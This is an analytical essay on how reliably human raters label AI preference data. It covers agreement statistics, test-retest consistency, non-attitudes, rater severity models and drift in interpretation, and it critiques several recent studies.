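Raters' scores can correlate perfectly even if the raters never give a response the same score, so correlation doesn't measure agreement, although researchers sometimes report it as if it did. If one rater gives three responses scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 because the scores rise together. Krippendorff's alpha, with squared differences as the distance, is 0.

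In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found this mistake in their own earlier analysis. Eight language models each summarized the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which the researchers at first described as "low but positive agreement".

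The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Such differences don't affect a correlation, but they lower alpha. Alpha was 0.014, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. One pair of raters had a correlation of 0.17 but an alpha of −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

Different average scores do less damage when every rater scores every model, as here, because a generous rater lifts all the models together. If generosity had been the only difference, the three raters would still have put the models in the same order. They did not. The rank correlations between their orderings of the eight models were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00, and removing a single rater changed the top-ranked model in two cases out of three. (How to separate a generous rater from one who reads the question differently is a further problem, which needs more than an agreement statistic.)

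### How much averaging helps

Developers can use data from raters who agree only moderately, because the average of several ratings is more reliable than one. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

R_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, such as a single-rater ICC, and R_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. If r is 0.40, averaging three raters gives a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67, and averaging five gives 2.0/2.6 = 0.77. Reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters, because each additional rater raises reliability less than the one before.

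The formula treats a rating as a shared signal plus an error that is independent for each rater. Averaging k ratings does not change the signal but divides the error variance by k. The emoji study fits the formula closely. Its single-rater ICC was 0.116, from which the formula predicts an ICC of 0.28 for the average of three raters. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated 0.282.

Rating more items can't always make up for having too few raters. Additional sentences average out the quirks of individual sentences, but a rater's liking for a particular model's style stays the same across all of them. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that reliably ranking the eight models on the 290 sentences would take 27 raters, and that three raters could not do it with any number of sentences. One of the three gave about a third of a point more for every extra emoji, while another gave slightly less. The panel's average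 favored models that produced many emojis, largely because of one rater's taste. When the researchers compared only summaries with the same number of emojis, the model in sixth place moved to first.

Spearman-Brown also fails when raters make the same mistake, because it counts everything they have in common as signal. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that human preference data favor longer responses overall. Suppose that 20% of the variation in single ratings comes from how helpful the responses are, 20% from a shared preference for length, and 60% from independent error. If length and helpfulness are unrelated, any two raters correlate at 0.40, and the formula gives a reliability of 0.77 for a panel of five. But only 38% of the variation in the panel's average reflects helpfulness. As more raters are added, reliability approaches 1, but the share reflecting helpfulness never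 exceeds 50%.

### Agreement without the intended reading

A shared misreading raises agreement between raters, as does a shared preference for longer responses. The three former fact-checkers, for example, all took "helpful" to mean informative. A developer could get a kappa near 1 by telling raters to choose whichever response has more words.

Raters can agree often even when they interpret the question differently. Suppose that in 60 of 100 pairs, one response is better on any sensible interpretation, perhaps because the other contains an obvious error. In the remaining 40, the choice depends on the interpretation. Two careful raters with unrelated interpretations would agree on the 60 clear pairs and, by chance, on about 20 of the others. Their agreement would be 80% and their kappa 0.60, higher than any unfiltered kappa or alpha in the table. If the developer replaced the clear pairs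 with pairs like the other 40, kappa would fall towards zero, even though neither rater had changed how they interpreted the question.

To find out whether raters read the question as intended, researchers must compare their answers with something other than one another's. Lv and colleagues mixed in pairs they had already judged themselves, and paused any expert who matched fewer than 80% of those judgments. Such checks can detect a misreading only if different readings would lead to different choices on the test pairs. The keyword-template proposals that the students rejected were good for catching inattention, but they would have lost under almost any reading of "better".

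## Does the same rater answer the same way twice?

Agreement between two raters can't show whether either would give the same answer again. Suppose they agree on 68 of 100 pairs. Each may have a settled view of every pair, and those views may differ on 32. Or both may lean the same way on every pair but follow that leaning only 80% of the time. They would then also agree on about 68 pairs, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, but each would match their own earlier choices on only about 68 pairs if asked again. A developer could fit a model to each rater with settled views, but raters who waver offer much less to fit.

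Researchers can separate these cases only by asking the same person again, which they seldom do. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of research on language processing and found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers reported test-retest agreement, though the measure wasn't relevant to many of the others. Where the papers gave enough detail, most had repeated the items within a single session, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

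They also ran their own experiment, with 50 items from each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive. Sixteen crowdworkers completed every task twice, two weeks apart. The workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time, not much more often than two different workers agreed (66.7%). Much of what looks like disagreement between people may therefore come from people changing their own answers. But the researchers had picked items that earlier raters had disagreed on, so answers in ordinary data would probably be more consistent.

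### Answers without opinions

People will answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. In 1947, the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans what they thought of the Metallic Metals Act, which did not exist, and 70% chose one of the opinions offered. The political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was low, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

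Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain non-attitudes too. They also cite a psychological finding that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. That is why "90% survival" and "10% mortality" can lead to different choices. They grant that two concrete responses often give a rater more to base an answer on than an abstract political question does, and they expect the problem to be worst for judgments about values, harm and political neutrality.

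They propose four checks, each of which puts what should be the same question to the same rater under different conditions.

| Check | What differs the second time | What a changed answer may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat over time | Only the date | No real opinion |
| Rewording | The words, but not the meaning | A preference built from the wording |
| Order | Which response comes first | A shortcut, such as favoring the first response |
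| Related items | The item, but not the value it concerns | No coherent position on that value |

For the first three checks, a rater's consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same answer. A rater who chose between two responses at random would have a consistency near 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues treat scores up to about 15 points apart as the same. The check on related items instead uses the correlation between a rater's scores.

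In most preference datasets, raters never see the same item twice, so the researchers looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and for reworded prompts in PluriHarms.

### The same response, scored twice

PRISM reports 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. But the two responses were identical in only 65 of the 136, so in the other 71 the rater may have given different scores because one response was better.

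An appendix gives a much higher rate, 54.9%, from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, which suggests that many of the differences come from the responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often raters change their minds about the same text.

The strictest test compared scores only when the prompt, response and model were all the same. This left 44 cases in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four kinds.

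| Kind | Example, with the rater's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Preference built on the spot | A neutral response about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A response that merely repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
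| Genuine but unsettled | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, as the researchers acknowledge. They selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical repeats received similar scores. The cases also aren't all independent, since the three scores for "Hello" probably account for three of them.

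The coding is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues did it themselves and report no measure of agreement between coders. They called a case a non-attitude when the response was clearly good or bad and they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Greetings and thanks nearly always fit that description, and the researchers coded all 18 such exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this link between content and category as evidence for their scheme, but it follows largely from the coding rule.

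The rater may instead have had an opinion about the greeting both times but answered different questions. A rater who asks "Was this a fitting reply?" could give it 100, and the same rater asking "Did I learn anything?" could give it 10. The same explanation could apply to the response about Kanye, which looks balanced to someone judging fairness and evasive to someone who wants an answer. Raters may also have been careless. Four of the nine PRISM examples that the researchers print include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which is easy to give without much thought.

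Abercrombie and colleagues' results suggest that such causes are hard to identify from the text alone. Two researchers labeled the study's items as ambiguous, subjective or straightforward. Their agreement ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the four tasks, and their final labels didn't predict which items crowdworkers had answered inconsistently.

### Two requests about a reactor

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts, shown in random order, from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful and accurate answer would be. The example given for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with child trafficking.

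No prompt appeared twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of prompts with similar meanings. Of 673 pairs of scores, 240 (35.7%) differed by at least 15 points. That total overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers expected a difference in four of the seven prompt pairs. In one of these, for instance, one prompt asked how a school records grades and the other asked what personal details the school keeps. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the expected direction, and the appendix counts them as consistent.

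The other three pairs made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In these pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for instructions to run a nuclear reactor dangerously. The request scored 100 asked how to override the boron controls and raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms. The request scored 0 asked for a plan to maximize power output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

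Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that this rater responded to the wording rather than its meaning. But the raters as a group also scored the second request lower, averaging 64.7 compared with 79.6 for the first. Maximizing power output sounds like something an operator might want, so some raters may have understood it as a different request.

For another pair, about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters moved by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. The individual changes canceled out, as random error would. To measure how much the wording contributed, researchers would also need to know how far scores move when the wording stays the same, but PluriHarms has no exact repeats.

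### Labels that flipped after filtering

The study's most quoted results concern what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this analysis they used a different measure of inconsistency, based on themes such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency of a rater on a theme = V_theme / V_random

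V_theme is the variance of the rater's scores for all prompts on the theme. V_random is the expected variance of the rater's scores for an equally large set of prompts, drawn at random from all the prompts they scored. The rater's scores on a theme count as consistent if V_theme / V_random is well below 1. If the ratio is near 1, they are little more consistent than scores for a random set of prompts.

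This ratio measures how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether anyone changed an answer. Some of those prompts are more harmful than others, because Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each request that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. A rater who distinguishes between mild and serious requests about self-harm will therefore look less consistent than one who gives them all the same score.

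The 18.6% is also doubtful. In the appendix, the researchers describe repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 prompts. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to add the results of two opposite filters. Some flips would probably occur with any half of the raters, since Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report no comparison with a random half.

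The 13-point shift has a similar problem. In the abstract, the researchers say that filtering moves average ratings by over 13 points. In the body, 13.19 points is the gap between the average scores of the more and less consistent halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

The more consistent half of the raters gave higher harm scores, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable judgments are biased towards permissiveness. But strictness itself might make raters look consistent.

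The ratio partly corrects for this. If a rater uses only the scores between 80 and 100, both variances shrink, and the ratio may stay the same. The correction fails when a rater is strict mainly in the harmful themes. For example, one rater might give 95 to every prompt about self-harm, mild or serious, and 5 to harmless prompts elsewhere. V_theme is then zero, so the ratio is zero. Another rater might give 5 to the mild prompts about self-harm and 95 to the serious ones, and divide the rest of the dataset in the same way. This rater has a ratio of about 1 and a lower average score, but both raters might repeat every score exactly a month later.

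The published correlation could therefore come from strictness, instability or both. Asking the same raters exactly the same questions again would show which. Without those repeats, the flipped labels are weak evidence that unstable answers distort a majority vote.

### Inattention or ordinary noise?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against blaming inconsistency on inattention, since it persists among raters who pass attention checks and score clear cases sensibly. The PluriHarms results partly support this. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the remaining 100 were not answering at random, since they gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones 6.6. But the full task typically took 65 minutes, and someone can pass three checks and still misread a prompt about boron. The researchers attribute four of the 44 cases from PRISM to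 confusion or careless reading.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a noise parameter can't distinguish a rater with a weak preference from one with no preference, or from one whose choice depends on the wording. This is their reply to statisticians who might want to handle the problem with better noise models, by giving each rater a reliability parameter, as in the extended Bradley-Terry model, and adding effects for particular items. They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. A developer would want to treat the other two cases differently, discarding answers without an opinion behind them but rewriting a prompt whose wording swayed the rater.

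The distinction is sound in principle, but making it in practice requires repeated answers under controlled conditions, which existing datasets lack. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that standard noise models handle bias towards permissive ratings worse than any other pattern, but that argument depends on the disputed ratio.

Cost is less of an obstacle, since 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project in the researchers' example. The researchers suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find people who answer almost at random but not to rank the others. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true consistency is 70% could easily score 60% or 80%. Whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models remains untested, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge.

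### Ten people after three days

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether raters judge AI responses the same way twice, as part of a study of whether people like assistants to use what they remember about them. Participants compared two responses to questions from their own ChatGPT history. A model wrote one response with access to the person's stored memories and the other without. The instructions asked which response participants "would prefer to receive as a user", so they didn't have to guess what someone else wanted.

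Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The overall rate of 68.0% is what one would expect from people who follow a fixed leaning 80% of the time. The other 24 answers were not all reversals, because participants could also answer "about the same". Some participants may have had good reason to change their answers. For example, one question concerned a presentation due the next day, and a person might judge advice about it differently once the presentation was over.

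Ten people are too few for precise conclusions. Even if all 75 answers were independent, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 60% to nearly 80%. The gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but Bradley-Terry also predicts more reversals when two responses are close in quality, so non-attitudes aren't needed to explain it. The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences.

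They also note that the model's accuracy, 72.8%, is close to the 73.9% repeat rate for strong preferences. But a model's accuracy could exceed that rate. If we ignore ties and assume that every pair is equally difficult, raters who repeat their answers 73.9% of the time give their usual answer about 85% of the time. A model that always predicted the usual answer would therefore match about 85% of their answers.

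Three days is also too short to reveal a slow change in how someone reads the question, which calls for measurements over months.

### The rater who is consistently wrong

None of the four checks can detect a rater who always misreads the question in the same way. Ruth, who took "helpful" to mean informative, would pass them all even if the developer wanted responses that were easy to act on.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest other methods for finding such raters, including interviewing raters and testing whether an item works differently for different groups. Rewording the rating question might also sometimes expose a misreading. If Ruth switched to the shorter response about blood pressure when asked which one "assists the user effectively", the developer would learn that her answer depended on the word "helpful". But if she read both versions as asking for information, rewording might not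 expose her misreading. The rewording analysis in PluriHarms varied the prompts and kept the rating question the same.

Selecting raters for consistency can therefore make a dataset less valid. Suppose raters are asked which response is more helpful, and the intended meaning is "easy to act on". Some raters read it that way 70% of the time and as "informative" the rest of the time, while others always read it as "informative". On pairs where the two readings favor different responses, the first group would repeat their own answers only 58% of the time, and the second group would do so every time. A developer who kept only the most consistent raters would be left with those who always misread the question.

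## How can a different reading be told from a stricter standard or a different value?

Suppose one rater gives a response 4 out of 5 for helpfulness and another gives it 2. The second rater may give everything low scores, take "helpful" to mean something else, or care more about a flaw that both of them noticed. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) trace faulty labels to five sources: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the identity of the rater. They point out that problems that look alike in the labels often need different remedies. Given the right data, statistical models can separate a stricter standard from the other two explanations fairly well, but they are much worse at separating a different reading from a different value.

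### A model with a term for strictness

Examination boards have long had to deal with examiners of unequal strictness. One of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives the odds that a rater chooses score k over the next lower score, k − 1:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

The left side is a log-odds. At 0 the two scores are equally likely, and at 1 the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one.

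| Term | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the response | A better response gets higher scores |
| δ | Difficulty of the criterion | Full marks may be harder to get for accuracy than for clarity |
| ρ | Severity of the rater | A stricter rater gives lower scores |
| τ_k | Threshold of the step from k − 1 to k | The step from 4 to 5 may be harder than the step from 3 to 4 |

Psychometricians call the criterion an "item". The formula treats a rater's severity as fixed, though the rater may become stricter or more lenient over time.

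For example, a scale from 1 to 3 might have a criterion difficulty of 0, a threshold of −1 for the step from 1 to 2, and a threshold of 1 for the step from 2 to 3. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict rater has a severity of 1. When the lenient rater scores a response with a quality of 1, the log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − (−1) − (−1) = 3, and the log-odds of a 3 over a 2 are 1 − 0 − (−1) − 1 = 1. Together, these log-odds determine the probability of each score.

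| Response | Rater | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better (θ = 1) | Lenient | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 |
| Better (θ = 1) | Strict | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Worse (θ = −1) | Lenient | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Worse (θ = −1) | Strict | 72% | 27% | 1% | 1.29 |

If the strict rater scored only the better response and the lenient rater only the worse one, both responses would average 2.00 and look equally good. The model can correct this only if both raters scored some of the same responses or other raters link them.

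The thresholds are also informative, since each step up the scale should be harder than the one before. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a case where this failed. The makers of a large hate-speech dataset offered five answers to a question about genocide, found that the thresholds did not work properly for human raters, and reduced the answers to two.

### Severity cancels in a comparison

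When one rater compares two responses, the same severity applies to both. If the rater's choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, it depends on the difference

(θ_A − δ − ρ) − (θ_B − δ − ρ) = θ_A − θ_B

When a rater chooses between responses A and B, the rater's constant severity and the difficulty of the criterion cancel out. A strict rater and a lenient rater choose A with the same probability, so constant severity distorts scores more than it distorts choices.

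Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another removes the effect of severity less completely, because the scale has a maximum and a minimum. Suppose both raters also score an excellent response with a quality of 3. The strict rater's average rises from 2.00 for the better response to 2.71 for the excellent one. The lenient rater's average rises only from 2.71 to 2.95, because it was already close to the maximum.

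Evidence from real raters is mixed. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), raters agreed on 57.3% of labels when they compared two responses and on 44.2% when they scored one response at a time. One would expect this difference if some raters were stricter than others, although raw agreement also depends on how many answers each format offers. The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study agreed no better on comparisons than on scores, which suggests that differences in strictness were not the main source of their disagreement.

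A difference in reading need not cancel. Suppose a rater's reading gives length a weight w, and x is the length of a response. The choice then depends on

(θ_A − θ_B) + w(x_A − x_B)

Ruth, who took "helpful" to mean informative, might have a w of 1, and Jean, who wanted something easy to act on, a w of −1. If two responses are otherwise equally good and A is one unit longer, Ruth chooses A 73% of the time and Jean 27%. Adjusting for severity can't remove this difference, because severity has already dropped out. The same applies to caution if one rater favors warnings and refusals and another penalizes them.

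Such a difference appears in scores as a rater-by-item interaction, meaning that a rater's strictness depends on what they are judging. Sachdeva and Boudol subtract a further term, μ, from the Rasch formula, with a separate value for every combination of rater and criterion. It is zero when a rater is equally strict on every criterion. They use it to study AI models as raters, but it works the same way for people. For length, the interaction is between the rater and the response, so Ruth would score long responses higher than her severity predicts and short ones lower.

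*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates weights of this kind for a pool of participants as a whole. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings added 1.93 points, and refusal and disclaimer language subtracted 2.14. On controversial topics, the weight on length was larger and the penalty for refusals was smaller, so even the pool's average weights depended on the subject.

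These averages do not show which participants differed from one another. They also leave most of the preferences unexplained. When participants later rated two responses from the same model, the weights predicted the preferred one in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

### Testing whether a question works the same way for two groups

Psychometricians test for group differences of this kind by looking for differential item functioning. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which an exam question functions differentially when two groups of candidates are equally able but one is more likely to answer it correctly. For harm ratings, raters replace candidates, overall strictness replaces ability, and calling a response harmful replaces answering correctly.

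Suppose 100 nurses and 100 teachers judge whether each of 40 responses to health questions is harmful. One response gives the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and no warning. The researcher groups the raters by how many of the other 39 responses they called harmful, then compares nurses' and teachers' judgments of the painkiller response within each group.

| Raters | Nurses: harmful | Nurses: not harmful | Teachers: harmful | Teachers: not harmful |
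|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called few other responses harmful | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Called many other responses harmful | 30 | 20 | 40 | 10 |

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the rows into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

In each row, A is the number of teachers who called the response harmful and B is the number who did not. C and D are the same counts for nurses, and N is the row total. α = (8 + 8)/(3 + 3) = 2.67, so at equal strictness, a teacher's odds of calling this response harmful are 2.67 times a nurse's. An α of 1 would mean no difference.

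Matching has removed the difference in general strictness, but the result still has several possible explanations. Teachers may take "harmful" to include a missing warning, while nurses apply it only to wrong advice. Nurses may know that the dose is safe. Or both groups may read the word the same way, but teachers may think it worse to risk an overdose than to annoy a user with warnings. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* describes differential item functioning as an item-by-group interaction, and finding such an interaction doesn't explain why the groups differ on that item.

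The test checks for measurement invariance, the condition that a question works the same way for every group of raters. If many responses show differential functioning, an average over both groups mixes two different quantities. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend the test for finding failures of invariance, but a developer can't use it to determine whether the groups read the question differently or hold different values.

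Matching can also miss a difference in reading. If teachers read "harmful" more broadly for every response, they will call more of the other 39 harmful as well, and matching will make them look merely strict. The researcher must also choose the right groups. Ruth and Jean could have the same age, nationality and profession, and comparing groups by any of these would miss the difference between them.

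*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) used related tests on ratings of hate speech. It tested measurement invariance between older and younger raters, and between raters who were high or low on each of five personality traits. Patterns of answers differed with age and personality, though the authors accept that this doesn't directly show how the raters' beliefs about hate speech differ.

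*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) found two differences between white raters and raters of color in 44,813 ratings of comments about people of color. White raters gave slightly higher hate-speech scores on average, and the content that predicted a high score differed between the groups. A severity term could account for the first difference but not the second. Raters of color were relatively more sensitive to material that depended on context, including Spanish-language conflict within a community. They may have understood those comments better, or understood them equally well and taken them more seriously. With so many ratings even small effects are statistically significant, and the two groups had broadly similar ideas of what a very hateful comment looks like.

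### A correction that changed a ranking

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) is the clearest attempt to correct human scores of AI output for rater severity. It reanalyzes data from an early OpenAI study of RLHF, in which 15 trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, including models trained with human feedback, models trained only to imitate good summaries, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. When two raters scored the same summary, their agreement (quadratically weighted kappa) ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy.

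Their version of the Rasch model gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can also detect centrality, the habit of keeping to the middle of the scale. Most raters had a severity near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also showed far more centrality than the others.

Before the correction, the model with the highest average rating was T5, which had learned by imitation, followed by another imitation model and then a model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some models had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

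This explanation is doubtful because most raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on. A strict rater would therefore have lowered the scores of all 19 sources and left their order much the same.

Some of the new ranking may also come from the way the researchers fitted the model. They fitted it separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint model that included the source. Adding the same number to every quality and every severity leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so each fit has its own arbitrary zero point. If raters gave one source low scores, that source's fit alone cannot show whether the summaries were poor or the raters were severe. The same rater's estimated severity did vary from source to source, and the researchers describe no step that would put the 19 fits on a common scale.

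Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The study is more convincing as a way to find raters like Rater 10, whom a developer could then retrain or question. It provides little evidence of how raters read the question, because the model assumes that each summary has one underlying quality. A rater who took "overall quality" to mean something unusual would look severe, erratic or both.

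### Principles behind the choices

Severity models were built for scores. For choices between responses, Buyl and colleagues try to identify which principles the labels favor, using the same 21 principles and two safety datasets as in their count of conflicts. They also count a pair as a consensus when at least one principle favors one response and none favors the other, and as indifference when no principle favors either.

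One conflict arose when a user asked how to convince a friend of atheism. One response asked whether it would help to consider how belief in God might be good for the friend, and the other asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend. The human label favored the first response, as did the principles "balance both sides" and "avoid harm", while "be helpful" and "be obedient" favored the second.

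This scheme gives three measures. The share of pairs in conflict or indifference shows how often the principles leave the choice to raters. The labels on conflict pairs show how raters rank the principles. "Arbitrariness" is the share of labels on consensus pairs that go against the consensus.

| Dataset and question | Labels against a consensus |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's harmlessness data (hh-rlhf) | 28.9% |
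| PKU-SafeRLHF: general preference | 14.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: which is more helpful? | 20.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: which is safer? | 14.0% |

"Arbitrariness" is a strong word for this, since the consensus rests on GPT-4o's judgment of each principle. GPT-4o's own general preferences went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 went against it in 9.3% and 15.6% of cases on Anthropic's data. Some of the human figure may therefore reflect GPT-4o's reading of the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether a response follows "reject cruelty" can take judgment.

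The PKU labels allow a more useful comparison because the dataset's makers asked more than one question. Buyl and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of principles by the percentage of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The ranking from the general preference differed from the "more helpful" ranking by 25.6% and from the "safer" ranking by 32.1%, with standard errors of about 4 percentage points.

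A known change in the question thus reordered between a quarter and a third of the pairs. If two raters who had supposedly answered the same question differed by that much, a developer would have reason to suspect that they had read it differently. The developer would need other evidence to confirm this, because raters who read the question the same way but hold different values would also rank the principles differently.

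### Asking the raters

Developers most often ask raters for a written reason. A specific reason, such as that a response "tells the user what to do tomorrow", can show how the rater interpreted the question, but one that only calls the response more helpful does not.

General statements about what people want have the same weakness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 answers in which PRISM participants described how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Some of those who asked for it wanted sourced claims, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. The counts are approximate, because two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). The answers also concern AI models in general, so they don't explain why anyone preferred a particular response.

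Questionnaires are also limited to what their designers thought to ask. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, but the survey of participants' priorities had not included it.

A developer can also narrow the question before collecting ratings. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in five countries ranked responses by how well each matched their own "preferences, values, and interests". The instructions told them to use their own opinion and no external rubric. This removes the doubt about whose preference a rater is reporting, so the remaining disagreements are more likely to reflect different values. Raters can still misread the prompt or disagree about what it asks for.

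Recording how raters work mainly helps detect carelessness. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse tracking to record how raters read a prompt and two responses. Raters reread a response in about half of the trials, usually the one they later chose, and seldom returned to the prompt. Rereading was associated with higher agreement between raters, and long reading times with lower agreement. Such records can show that a rater never opened the second response, but they can't show what a careful rater was looking for.

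Survey researchers have two methods for finding out how people read a question. One is the cognitive interview, in which a person thinks aloud while answering and the interviewer then asks questions such as "What did 'helpful' mean to you here?" Ruth, Omar and Jean would probably reveal their three readings within a few minutes. Because interviews take time, researchers usually hold only a few, enough to discover what readings exist but not how common each one is. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had labeled data themselves, but the interviews were about how their projects were run and where problems arose.

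Anchoring vignettes are a few described cases that every rater scores in addition to the ordinary material. Suppose the vignettes are a weak, a middling and a strong response. A strict rater scores them 1, 2 and 4, and gives a new response 3. A lenient rater scores them 2, 3 and 5, and gives the new response 4. The raters give the new response different scores, but both place it between the middling and the strong vignette, so they agree about its quality.

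The method assumes that raters use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for everything else, and that they all understand the vignettes alike. A different reading breaks the second assumption, which can be informative. If the vignettes were a short plan and a long explanation, Ruth and Jean would rank them in opposite order. No shift of the scale could reconcile their rankings, so a developer would know which raters to interview.

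No one seems to have published a study using anchoring vignettes on AI preference data, or interviewing raters in this way about their preference labels. Either would cost little compared with a typical dataset.

### Two raters with identical labels

Lena, a hypothetical fourth rater, always makes the same choices as Omar. Both prefer the more reassuring response, Omar because he thinks "helpful" means reassuring. Lena thinks it means whatever serves the user best overall, and she values peace of mind above information and practical advice. Because their labels always match, estimates of their severity, weights and ranking of principles match too, and collecting more labels would not tell the two apart.

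A developer has to ask Omar and Lena further questions to learn who read the word differently and who holds a different value. The developer could define "helpful" as easy to act on, then ask which response fits that definition and, separately, which response the assistant ought to give. If only the word had misled Omar, he would now choose the practical response both times. Lena would choose the practical response for the first question and the reassuring one for the second.

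## How is drift in interpretation measured?

Drift is a change over time in how one rater, or the whole pool, reads or applies the same question. A preference project can run for months, and in that time a rater who took "helpful" to mean informative may come to value brevity, or a whole team may lose patience with disclaimers. The methods for separating a stricter standard from a different reading mostly treat each rater as unchanging. Drift usually shows up as a change in the average score or in how often raters choose a certain kind of response, but both can also change for other reasons.

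### What can move an average

If average helpfulness scores fall between March and June, a developer can narrow down the cause by having two raters score the same new responses and by having raters rescore some old ones.

| What changed | Two raters on the same new responses | The same raters on old responses |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's standard or reading | The gap between this rater and the others changes | Only this rater's answers change |
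| The whole pool's standard or reading | The gap stays the same | Everyone's answers change, often gradually |
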